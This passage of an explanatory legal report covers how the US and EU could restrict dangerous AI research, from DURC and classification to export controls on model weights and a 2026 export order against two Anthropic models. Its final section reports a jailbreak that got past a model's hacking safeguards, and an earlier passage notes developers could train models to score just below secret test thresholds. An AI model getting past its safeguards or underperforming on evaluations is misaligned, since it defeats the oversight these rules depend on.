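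Grinbaum and Adomaitis would go much further and apply DURC to language models. They see nothing in the Fink report's definition that confines it to biology, and they rewrite the advisory board's seven categories for AI. The category for making a pathogen more harmful becomes one for models that generate persuasive disinformation or strengthen cyberattacks. The category for overcoming a vaccine becomes one for evading countermeasures such as watermarks and fact-checking software. The category for helping a pathogen escape detection or treatment becomes one for unpredictable or undetectable behaviour in digital systems. They conclude that research on powerful generative AI should be classed as DURC, partly because the label would make politicians and the public take its effects on society more seriously.

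The rewritten categories are hard to apply because they describe a technology, whereas the biological ones describe experiments. A reviewer can ask whether a project will make a particular virus resist a particular drug. But training a better general-purpose model may improve its essays, computer code and fraudulent emails at once, so there is no short list of dangerous experiments to pause. Nearly every gain in fluency makes fake text harder to spot, so a reviewer who took the categories literally would have to flag most of the field. Grinbaum and Adomaitis raise part of this objection themselves when they call language models a "generalist technology" and warn of unforeseen misuses that current tests do not cover.

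A narrower extension looks more workable. A committee could anticipate the specific dangerous result of the flaw-finding project, or of a project to design toxins. For general models, developers could test the trained model for particular abilities, although the review would then come only after training. US officials took a related approach in 2023 with the term "dual-use foundation model", which applies to a model rather than an experiment.

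### RAND's "information hazard of concern"

Atanda and colleagues needed a rule for RAND's own biosecurity research, which includes work on AI in biology and often falls outside the federal lists. They start from Bostrom's definition of an information hazard and observe that most information could conceivably help or harm. They therefore single out the "information hazard of concern", which is information that someone could misapply, with little or no modification, to pose a significant threat with broad consequences. They call this definition "synonymous" with the government's 2024 definition of DURC.

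Their procedure scores the probability and impact of misuse on five-point scales. A grid combines the two scores to place the research in one of four classes: no risk, some risk, major risk or critical risk. Low-risk work goes ahead freely. Researchers with riskier results may continue but must hold back details such as methods or data, and in rare cases the organisation stops the project. An independent review body checks the judgements of the lead researcher and the managers.

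Equating information hazards with DURC gives Bostrom's very broad concept a threshold, in terms that biosecurity reviewers already know. It also lets the DURC test apply to research that involves no listed organism or federal grant. An analyst who finds that a chatbot is unexpectedly helpful with some step in making a pathogen has somewhere to report the finding, even if their organization does no laboratory work.

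But the two terms differ in scope. Atanda and colleagues limit their framework to information, and acknowledge that DURC also covers products and technologies. A dangerous virus in a freezer, for example, could be a product of DURC, but it is not information. In AI, a written account of how to train a toxin-designing model could be an information hazard of concern, but the model's weights would probably fall outside the framework, even though a thief could use them sooner than the written account.

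In other respects, RAND's term is broader than DURC. The government's definition covered only life-sciences research whose dangerous results experts could reasonably anticipate. RAND's wording has neither limit, so it can apply to a discovery nobody anticipated or to a summary of existing papers. This suits a think tank, which often has to decide how to handle a report after writing it.

Equating the two also obscures a difference in authority. A funding agency could refuse to approve a DURC plan and withdraw funding, while RAND's framework relies heavily on self-regulation and binds only organisations that choose to adopt it. In July 2026, the government also replaced the definition on which the framework rests. A university that followed the framework exactly could approve a project that federal policy forbids because of accident risk, or withhold a computational result that federal policy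 would let it publish.

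## When can a government classify AI research?

The US government can classify AI research that it pays for, carries out or controls. It has no general power to classify what a private laboratory discovers with its own money, even if the discovery is dangerous. Congress has made two exceptions, for nuclear information and for inventions described in patent applications, but neither covers most AI findings.

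Presidents wrote most of the rules on classification, which are now in Executive Order 13526. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* suggests that Congress might examine the practice of letting the executive branch set so much of classification policy.

### The four conditions

Under the White House order, an official may classify new information only if four conditions all hold.

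Only someone with "original classification authority" can decide to classify research. The president, the vice president and the heads of certain agencies have it, along with officials who have received it in writing. A company engineer can't classify anything, but an engineer who works under a government contract or grant and believes a result needs classifying must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide.

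The government must also own or control the information, or have produced it or had someone produce it. Most private AI research doesn't meet this condition. The flaw-finding method would meet it if the NSA had paid for it under a contract. The order doesn't define "control", so it's somewhat unclear whether the condition covers results that a company produces for itself while working closely with an agency.

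The information must also concern one of eight listed subjects. AI is not among them, but the list includes cryptology, scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure relating to national security. A method for finding software flaws would easily meet this requirement.

Finally, the official must conclude that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage. Expected damage makes the information Confidential, serious damage makes it Secret, and exceptionally grave damage makes it Top Secret. An official with significant doubt about the need to classify must leave the information unclassified. "National security" here means national defence or foreign relations, so a finding that would help thieves empty people's bank accounts could fail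 this test even if it were a serious information hazard.

### Bars, time limits and leaks

Officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking or mistakes, prevent embarrassment, restrain competition, or delay the release of something that needs no protection. The ban on restraining competition depends on the official's purpose. An official would break it by classifying an AI test as a favour to one company, to keep its rivals from learning about the test, but not by classifying the same test for security reasons, even if the companies that had already seen it gained an advantage.

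The order also bars officials from classifying basic scientific research information that is "not clearly related to the national security". This rule would probably protect a general result about why larger models learn faster, but it might not protect an equally abstract result about codes, because cryptology is on the order's list of subjects that can be classified.

Outsiders can do little to enforce these prohibitions. The order gives companies no rights enforceable in court. People with authorised access may challenge a classification within the agency and then appeal to an interagency panel. Someone without access can request a declassification review or sue for the document under the Freedom of Information Act, but judges usually defer to the agency's view of how dangerous disclosure would be.

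The official who classifies information also sets a date or event for its declassification, normally within ten years and at most 25, with narrow exceptions such as the identities of spies and key design concepts for weapons of mass destruction. A leak does not declassify the information sooner, so a contractor's employee who finds a classified AI evaluation on a public website must still treat it as classified.

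Officials can also classify a collection of unclassified items if the collection reveals something new that meets the test for classification. For example, a training data set that a government laboratory assembled from public papers might be classified even though each paper is unclassified.

### Restricted Data and the hydrogen bomb article

Executive Order 13526 leaves nuclear secrets to the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which applies even to information the government doesn't own. The Act defines Restricted Data as all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of materials such as plutonium and enriched uranium, or the use of those materials to produce energy, unless the government has declassified the data. No official has to decide to classify such information, which is why lawyers call it "born secret". Anyone who discloses it with reason to believe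 that it will injure the United States or help a foreign nation can go to prison for up to ten years. The government can also ask a court to block a disclosure beforehand.

The government used that last power in *United States v. The Progressive* (1979). Howard Morland, a freelance writer without a security clearance, had worked out roughly how a hydrogen bomb functions from published sources, interviews and tours of weapons plants. *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to print his article to show that nuclear secrecy was ineffective. The Department of Energy saw a draft, and the government argued that the article contained Restricted Data even if all his material was unclassified.

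Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction in March 1979. He thought the article, though not a do-it-yourself guide to the bomb, might help a medium-sized country build one faster, and he considered that harm grave enough to justify stopping publication. During the case, an investigator found a weapons report on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library; the government had declassified it by mistake. In September, a Madison newspaper printed a letter from another amateur describing much the same design. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article that November.

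The case is a weak precedent for either side. One trial judge accepted that the government could apply the Act to a private citizen's own deductions, but the appeal ended before a higher court could rule. The injunction lasted about six months, which also shows how hard it is to keep a result secret when other people can reach it independently.

The Atomic Energy Act makes no exception for information produced by machines. If a privately trained AI model correctly worked out an unpublished feature of a nuclear bomb, its answer would seem to be Restricted Data as soon as it was generated, though no court appears to have considered the question. The method for training the model would not be Restricted Data, because it isn't data about nuclear weapons or materials.

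### Patent secrecy orders

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also applies to privately funded work, but only after an inventor applies for a patent. The Patent Office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. An order lasts a year, and the office can renew it repeatedly. Inventors who comply can claim compensation. Disobeying an order can lead to loss of the right to a patent and up to two years in prison.

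A little over 6,000 of these secrecy orders were in force at the end of the 2022 fiscal year, after several years of increases, according to figures the Patent Office released to the Federation of American Scientists, a group that tracks government secrecy. Many cover inventions the government paid for.

In 1978, the NSA obtained secrecy orders on a computer scientist's encryption device and on a voice scrambler designed by a group of private inventors. The government lifted both orders within months, after public protests. A group of academics and officials then proposed that researchers voluntarily show cryptography papers to the NSA before publication, because the agency had no general power to demand them.

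An AI company can avoid the Act by not seeking a patent. Many would not seek one anyway, because patent applications normally become public and competitors could learn from them how the method works. The flaw-finding company has told nobody about its method, so the Patent Office has no application to put under a secrecy order.

### Directive 189 and university research

President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189 (1985) followed a dispute over whether Soviet scientists were learning too much from American universities. It deals with research that the government funds but does not want to run in secret. The directive covers "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. It excludes proprietary research and industrial development.

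Under the directive, an agency that wants to restrict the results of federally funded fundamental research must classify them. The agency should decide this before it awards the grant, so that a university can refuse secret work. If the agency doesn't classify the research, it may not restrict how scientists conduct or report it, except where a statute allows. That exception allows restrictions under export law, which has its own exclusion for fundamental research. Condoleezza Rice, then the national security adviser, confirmed in 2001 that the directive was still policy.

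This rule was meant to prevent a vague middle category of research that is unclassified but too sensitive to publish. The 2012 policy on dual-use life-sciences research followed the rule by making classification one of the last resorts for research whose risks could not be managed, along with withdrawing funding and asking scientists to redact papers voluntarily. The 2026 life-sciences policy is harder to reconcile with the rule because it bars releases that compromise national security even when the research is unclassified.

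A university group with a federal grant to study AI training can rely on Directive 189 if an official asks it to hold back an unclassified paper. The directive does not cover a company that studies the same question with its own money, though such a company needs it less.

### Can officials classify a private laboratory's result?

If a laboratory has no government contract or grant, uses no classified information and applies for no patent, officials cannot currently classify its AI result unless it contains nuclear information. They can ask the laboratory to keep the result secret, buy the work, or apply other laws such as export controls, which the government used in June 2026 to restrict two of Anthropic's models.

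For example, on 2 December 2026, the NSA and two other US offices announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. The offices said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). Anthropic had published theoretical work on one family of codes a few days earlier, but a US official quoted in Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* said the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery.

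The NSA had apparently already tried to slow the research. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause*, the New York Times and the Financial Times reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography work. The New York Times, citing unnamed sources, added that a small, separate team was to do any further work in close coordination with the NSA. Neither the agency nor the companies have confirmed or denied this. If the reports are right, the NSA requested a pause in work on one of the subjects named in the classification order, as one would expect if it had no power to require one.

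Cooperating with the NSA could allow the government to classify a small team's AI research. If the team worked under an NSA contract, the government could classify the results as information produced for the government. If the team used secret NSA findings, any paper repeating them would have to carry the same classification. The hardest case would be a company team that shared its own results with the NSA informally, because a lawyer could argue either way about whether the government then "controlled" those results.

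For the government to classify private AI results in general, Congress would have to pass something like the Atomic Energy Act for AI. Congress would need to define the protected information, decide whether it includes model weights as well as findings, specify whether it becomes secret when it is created or only after an official's decision, and set penalties. The definition would be difficult to draft because bomb design is a fairly narrow subject, whereas a method that makes a model better at attacking computers may also make it better at ordinary programming.

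Such a law would also face constitutional challenges. In the Pentagon Papers case (1971), the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War, although several justices gave weight to the fact that no statute authorised the government to stop them. The *Progressive* case suggests that a judge may accept a ban if Congress has enacted one and the danger is extreme. A company could also demand compensation for the loss of a valuable secret, as the patent law already allows.

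In Britain, the National Security Act 2023 protects information if access to it is restricted, or could reasonably be expected to be restricted, for the safety or interests of the United Kingdom. The government need not own the information or have marked it secret. A person commits an offence by obtaining or disclosing it for a purpose that they know, or ought to know, is prejudicial to the country, if they act for a foreign power or intend to benefit one. A separate offence covers passing trade secrets to foreign powers. The Act could therefore protect a British AI company's result from foreign spies even if the government did not fund the work, but it does not give officials a general power to stop the company from publishing it.

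### A nuclear filter built from secret knowledge

The government can also help a company guard against a danger without telling its engineers the secrets involved. In August 2025, Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, announced a program, called a classifier, that distinguishes worrying from harmless discussions of nuclear subjects in conversations with Anthropic's model, Claude.

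The agency's experts knew which questions would matter to someone building a bomb, but they couldn't explain this directly to engineers who lacked clearances. Anthropic didn't want to hand over its users' conversations. The agency therefore wrote an unclassified list of warning signs that it could share with Anthropic but not with the public. Anthropic used the list to generate artificial conversations and tested the classifier on them.

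Anthropic reported that the classifier sorted about 96 per cent of conversations correctly in preliminary tests, though real users who want to avoid detection may write differently from a model imitating them. Still, the arrangement gave the company a classifier it could not easily have built alone. Someone without access to nuclear secrets has trouble judging whether a model's answer about a bomb is dangerous or merely sounds impressive, and publishing a correct answer to find out may be a crime.

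### Is the government's framework for testing models classified?

*Executive Order 14409* (2026), President Trump's June order on AI and cybersecurity, treats the government's tests separately from its arrangements with developers. A classified process assesses models' cyber capabilities and sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify.

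Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which developers can ask whether a model is covered and give the government access to it before other trusted partners receive it. This part of the order does not use the word "classified". The order also states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that the president would have needed an existing or new statute to impose licensing through this order anyway.

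The government finished the framework by the start of August. The best available evidence suggests that officials have withheld it without classifying it. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the tests and thresholds are classified and that the framework is "not classified, but it is not public either". This is only one trade-press report, though it fits the wording of the order. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* described the framework as "confidential", apparently in the everyday sense and not as a reference to Confidential, the lowest level of classification.

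The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), and it appears not to have been released in November either. If an agency withholds a document that isn't classified, it can't use the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for classified information to refuse a request for it, and must rely on another exemption. However, Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify a document after someone has requested it, provided that the document meets the four conditions and a senior official is personally involved.

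There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret. A column in Semafor, a news outlet, argues that early access is mainly useful for giving the US government a head start on what is coming, which could help it attack and defend computer systems. Hostile governments would also learn from a published test which abilities the NSA takes most seriously. Developers who knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them, or at least to score just below the threshold.

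Those arguments apply less well to the rules of the process. The same column points out that governments do not use secret methods to approve medicines or test car safety, because secrecy gives the public little reason to trust the result. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* by AI policy consultant De Mooy (2026) accepts that some technical detail should stay classified but argues that developers should be able to predict whether a model will need review. She notes that export officials have long published thresholds, such as encryption key length, while keeping their assessment methods secret.

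The comparison with encryption is only partly convincing, because a company can count the bits in a key but can't calculate its score on a test it has never seen. De Mooy suggests a public screen based on computing power or general capabilities, followed by the secret tests. Earlier rules and proposals used the total number of calculations in training, such as 10²⁶, which a developer can estimate before it starts. De Mooy acknowledges that developers can stay just below such a threshold, and that later training can make a model much more capable without crossing it. A company could use a computing threshold to judge whether to expect a review, but the threshold would be a poor guide to whether the model was dangerous.

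Critics also object to who has seen the rules. Constantin reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that developers of open-source models were largely left out, and that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published. This does not show that anyone violated the ban on classifying information to restrain competition. The framework is apparently unclassified, so the ban doesn't apply to it. Whether classifying the thresholds violated the ban depends on why officials did it, though small developers are at the same disadvantage either way.

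*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that secrecy makes it easier for a president to favour some companies. It cites the June export restrictions as a reason developers may not feel free to refuse a "voluntary" review. Conner also wrote the October article, so the two are not independent assessments. The risk of favouritism is a reason to publish who gets early access and why, which would not reveal any test questions. De Mooy also wants the government to publish how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. The NSA could release this information each year while keeping every test secret.

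## When does technical knowledge become a controlled export?

Export law can restrict privately funded research that officials have no power to classify. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover civilian and dual-use items, and the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover arms.

### From "technology" to a control number

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) define "technology" broadly enough to include most practical know-how about an item. They apply to nearly everything in the United States and to US-origin items anywhere, according to *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the part of the rules in which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security defines their coverage. But an item can be "subject to the EAR" and still not need a licence.

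To find out whether an export needs a licence, a company looks for the item on the Commerce Control List. Each entry has a five-character control number, such as 4E091. The first digit gives the category (here, computers), and the letter gives the type of item. The University of Montana's export glossary lists the five types as equipment (A), test and production equipment (B), materials (C), software (D) and technology (E). The entry also gives the reasons for control, and a chart shows which destinations need a licence for each reason. Items not on the list are labelled EAR99 and can usually be exported without a licence, except to embargoed countries, to prohibited users or for prohibited uses.

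Most technology entries depend on another listed item. The University of Washington's *General Technology Note* reproduces the basic rule, which controls technology "required" for developing, producing or using something on the list. In the EAR, "required" covers only the information peculiarly responsible for the controlled performance. If a chip is listed for its speed, the design technique that makes it fast needs a licence, but advice on its packaging may not need one.

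The entry closest to the company's flaw-finding method covers technology for developing "intrusion software", roughly programs that get past a computer's defences to take data or change how the computer behaves. The entry might cover a method that also writes working attacks, but not one that only finds flaws. It exempts reports of flaws to the people responsible for fixing them, so the company could warn a foreign software maker. A general discovery about training AI models cheaply would probably not be listed.

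### Exports that never leave the building

An export includes sending an item out of the United States in any manner. It also includes the "release" of technology or source code, the human-readable form of a program, to a foreign person inside the country. A release can be a conversation, an email or an inspection that reveals the technology. The law treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

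"Foreign person" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports* notes that the rule does not apply to naturalised citizens or permanent residents. Refugees and people with asylum are also exempt. A company therefore needs no licence to explain a controlled technique to a Chinese engineer with a green card, but may need one to explain it to her colleague on a temporary work visa.

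Whether sharing technology counts as an export depends on what the recipient learns. The University of Pittsburgh's *EXPORT (EAR 734.2(B)(1) AND ITAR 120.17)* advises staff that a foreign researcher in the United States can operate a controlled machine without a licence, but showing the researcher the technology behind it may require one. Sending unclassified technology abroad does not count as an export if the company protects the file with strong end-to-end encryption and does not deliberately store it in certain countries. Knowingly giving someone the password then requires the same permission as giving them the contents.

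### Technical data under the arms rules

ITAR uses the term "technical data" for information about defence articles, which are the weapons and other military items on the US Munitions List. Instructions for building a missile's guidance system would qualify. As Berkeley Lab explains, the term also covers information under an invention secrecy order and software directly related to defence articles. It excludes general scientific principles commonly taught in schools and universities, information in the public domain, and basic descriptions of what a defence article does.

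Technology may or may not be subject to the EAR, whereas technical data is by definition subject to ITAR, as the Bureau of Industry and Security notes in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations*, a proposal to bring the two sets of rules closer together. Published information is therefore not technical data under ITAR.

ITAR is also stricter about nationality. According to a briefing on JD Supra, which carries law firms' articles, the State Department treats a release as an export to every country where the recipient holds or has held citizenship or permanent residency. If an engineer was born an Iranian citizen and later became Canadian, telling him about a controlled technique is an export to Canada under the EAR, but to both Canada and Iran under ITAR.

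### How publication removes the control

Unclassified technology generally stops being subject to the EAR once someone makes it available to the public without restricting its further distribution. It is enough to post it on an open website or present it at a conference that interested members of the public can attend. Sending a manuscript to a foreign journal also counts as publication if the author intends the information to become public on acceptance. Dutch officials, by contrast, demanded an export licence for Fouchier's bird flu paper.

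The second exclusion covers fundamental research. The EAR define this as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Both university and company research can qualify, including applied research. ITAR has a similar exclusion, but only for research at accredited American universities and colleges.

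Under the EAR, the exclusion depends on what the researchers plan to do with the results. If a company decides to keep them proprietary, the technology becomes subject to the rules, though it can qualify for the exclusion again once the restrictions on publication end. A laboratory that withholds a dangerous finding out of caution therefore brings it under export law, whereas publishing it would have taken it out. The laboratory would need a licence to share the finding only if the technology were listed and the rules required a licence for the recipient's country.

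Officials choose which technologies to control by considering whether they could strengthen a foreign army or help spread weapons. After that, whether someone needs a licence to share information depends mostly on who will receive it. An engine maker may need a licence to discuss a controlled way of cooling turbine blades with one visiting foreign engineer, even though the technique alone couldn't be used to hurt anyone. A hobbyist who posts a new method for disabling hospital computers ordinarily wouldn't need one, because the post makes the method available to everyone.

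The EAR restrict US persons from certain activities that support nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, even if the information they use is published. Some files also remain subject to the EAR after publication, such as a file posted online that is ready to load into a 3D printer to make a gun. Officials can evidently keep controls on a published artefact that works as a tool, but they have done so for specific kinds of file and have not adopted a general rule for dangerous information.

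### The European version

The European Union's dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821, took effect in September 2021 and covers items with both civil and military uses, including those that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction. Its definition of technology is close to the American one, and emailing listed technology out of the EU is an export, but the regulation has no general deemed-export rule. A company in Paris can usually discuss a listed technique with a foreign employee in its office. It may need permission to give technical assistance to a visitor from outside the EU if the authorities warn it of a weapons-related use.

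Like the EAR, the EU regulation leaves out technology that is in the public domain. It also exempts "basic scientific research", meaning work done principally to gain new knowledge of fundamental principles and not primarily aimed at a practical goal. This exemption is narrower than the American one. A university group that develops a better way to train AI models and plans to publish it would easily meet the US definition of fundamental research. In Europe, the work's practical aim could count against it. The group would then have to argue that the method is not on the control list, which it probably isn't, or wait until the paper is public. The EU's control list does not appear to cover AI model weights as such.

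The regulation covers abuse by the recipient more fully for cyber-surveillance items. An exporter needs a licence for unlisted items of this kind if the authorities tell it that they may be intended for internal repression or serious human rights violations. But this requirement too depends on the customer and the intended use.

### Is code speech?

The rule that publication ends control worked badly for encryption, because programmers wanted to publish software that the US government wanted to control. In the early 1990s the State Department treated strong encryption programs as munitions. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had devised an encryption method called Snuffle, and officials told him he needed an arms licence to publish its code. He sued in 1995, arguing that this violated his freedom of speech.

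President Clinton moved export control of most civilian encryption to the Commerce Department in 1996, but posting encryption source code online still generally required a licence. A federal trial judge ruled for Bernstein, and in May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed 2–1. The panel reasoned that cryptographers use source code to exchange ideas, as mathematicians use equations, and that the licensing system therefore restrained speech in advance and gave officials too much discretion over it.

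The Ninth Circuit's ruling in Bernstein's case has no binding force, though it is the one people usually mean when they say that the courts have declared code to be speech. The court withdrew the opinion a few months later to rehear the case before more judges. The government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing, and the case returned to the trial court. A judge dismissed it in 2003 after the government gave assurances that it would not enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein's work.

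The ruling in the other case still stands. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for a course on computers and the law. Officials told him that he could export a printed chapter containing the code, but would need a licence to export the same code in electronic form. He lost at trial in 1998. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to communicate. The judges added that code also makes computers do things, which can justify regulating it more than an essay. They sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were valid, because the rules had changed. The decision binds federal trial courts in four states, but it only establishes that the government must justify such a restriction.

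The EAR still makes the distinction Junger complained about. A printed book of encryption source code is outside the rules, but an electronic copy is subject to them unless it meets the conditions for publicly available code. For unusual kinds of encryption, one of those conditions is emailing a notice to the Commerce Department and the NSA.

Neither case settled the status of model weights. A paper explaining how to train a model has a stronger claim to protection than the code in either case, because it is ordinary scientific writing. Weights have a weaker claim under the reasoning in both cases, because people cannot read billions of numbers and seldom use them to explain ideas. A developer could reply that researchers study published weights and that posting them is a way to share scientific results. No court appears to have decided the question.

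### A control number for model weights

In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule added some model weights to the control list under a new control number, 4E091. The letter E classifies the weights as technology rather than software, which resolved the doubt about whether a file of weights could count as "technology" for the models the rule covered.

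The entry covered closed-weight models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The rule required a licence to send these weights to any country, with exceptions for certain companies in low-risk destinations. It also covered weights that foreign developers produced with controlled advanced chips, so a company outside the United States could need an American licence to move a model it had trained itself.

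To justify the rule, officials cited an intelligence assessment that AI models could support military and cyber operations, make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction, and assist mass surveillance. They chose to control the weights because a model's code and basic design are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct, while new weights are much harder to produce. Thieves can also copy weights and send them anywhere instantly. But the department wanted foreign customers to benefit from American AI, so the rule placed no new restrictions on using a model through its developer's servers.

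The rule required no licence for open-weight models, so publishing a model's weights would have removed the control. A company with a private model above the threshold might have needed a licence to copy the weights to its own data centre in India, but it could have posted them online without one. Anyone could then have downloaded them, including a foreign army or any other user the control was meant to exclude.

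The exemption for published model weights follows from the EAR's treatment of published information, and the Commerce Department described it as consistent with its general practice. It was also practical, because a company that has spent heavily on its best model has a strong commercial reason not to give the weights away, and an attempt to license publication would have raised the constitutional question that the encryption cases left open. But a rule that relies on commercial self-interest stops working if a company decides that openness is good for business. The exemption is also hard to defend as a judgement about danger, because publishing a model's weights does not make the model less useful to a weapons maker.

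### A rescinded rule that is still in the code

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. Many writers have since treated the rule as gone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) dates the rescission to President Trump's return to office. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay on the June 2026 order restricting two of Anthropic's models, also describes the rule as rescinded.

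GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by the office that audits the government for Congress, found that the department had announced it was rescinding the rule but had not formally done so. The department told GAO that the rule would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until the department completed a new rulemaking. GAO concluded in May 2026 that the rule remained legally in effect, and that the policy of not enforcing it was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress. The decision did not order the department to resume enforcement.

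The law firm Miller & Chevalier reported in its mid-2026 review that the department had still not formally rescinded the rule. In August the official text still extended US jurisdiction to foreign-made weights under 4E091, and later that month a licence exception in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, still mentioned 4E091. No replacement rule on weights appears to have followed. An exporter of closed weights can reasonably expect the department not to enforce the licence requirement, but the exporter's lawyers cannot say that the requirement has been repealed.

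### The remote access bill

The AI Diffusion Rule did not regulate remote use, and export controls have not traditionally covered foreign customers who use American software over the internet. Rozenshtein says the U.S. House of Representatives passed the *Remote Access Security Act* in January 2026 because of this gap. The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute that authorizes the EAR, so that the Commerce Department could regulate remote access as well as exports.

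H.R. 2683 defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than the item's physical location. The commerce secretary would also have to determine that using the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The bill would give the Commerce Department power to write regulations and require licences. This is more limited than the description in Bloomberg Government's *H.R. 2683, Remote Access Export Controls* (2026), which says the bill prohibits foreign entities from such access without a licence. The department would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations but would not need their approval.

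The definition could cover a Chinese company that rents advanced chips in a data centre abroad. It could also cover someone who sends questions to a model, if the model is an item subject to the EAR and the secretary makes the required finding. The bill would make the legal test depend more directly on risk than the deemed-export rule does. The secretary would judge that risk, however, and the restriction would still apply only to foreign persons.

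The House passed the bill 369 to 22, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, where it remained in August 2026, according to PolicySoup's bill-tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*. WTFVote's *Remote Access Security Act* lists a Senate version that was introduced in December 2025 and went to the same committee. Neither version appears to have become law. If the Senate does not act before this Congress ends in early January 2027, both bills will lapse and supporters will have to reintroduce them.

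## Is using an AI model an export?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export law to stop foreigners from using two AI models that customers could reach only through the developer's servers. The department withdrew the order after 18 days, and no court appears to have ruled on whether it was lawful.

The models were Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against its use for hacking. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems.

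### From the letter to the lifting

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a News Times reprint of a Bloomberg story, quotes the letter's main sentence, which required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, including those working in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

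Anthropic turned both models off for every customer the same day, including Americans. The company explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

Export lawyers call this kind of order an "is informed" letter. Officials tell a company that it needs a licence, and the requirement applies at once, without public notice or comment. The department had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out that those letters dealt with specific customers. It calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

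Talks followed, and according to Fortune (2026), officials told Anthropic that they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

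Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026) report in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* that, according to Lutnick, Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks in the models, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on protocols for Fable, Mythos and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the licence requirement back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

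### Two accounts of the bypass

Both sides agree that the dispute began with a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found this one in Fable 5. The two sides disagree about how dangerous it was and how Anthropic responded when officials raised it.

According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the government's side, saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks also said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that Anthropic had refused, and that the export order was a reluctant last resort. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source familiar with the calls claims that the company dismissed the first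 warnings. A source close to Anthropic replies that officials gave the company no details and that it never refused to fix anything.

Anthropic responded on the day of the order with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), calling the jailbreak narrow and the software flaws it had exposed minor and already known. After reviewing Amazon's report with the government, Anthropic said that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. The Amazon researchers had also obtained code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration.

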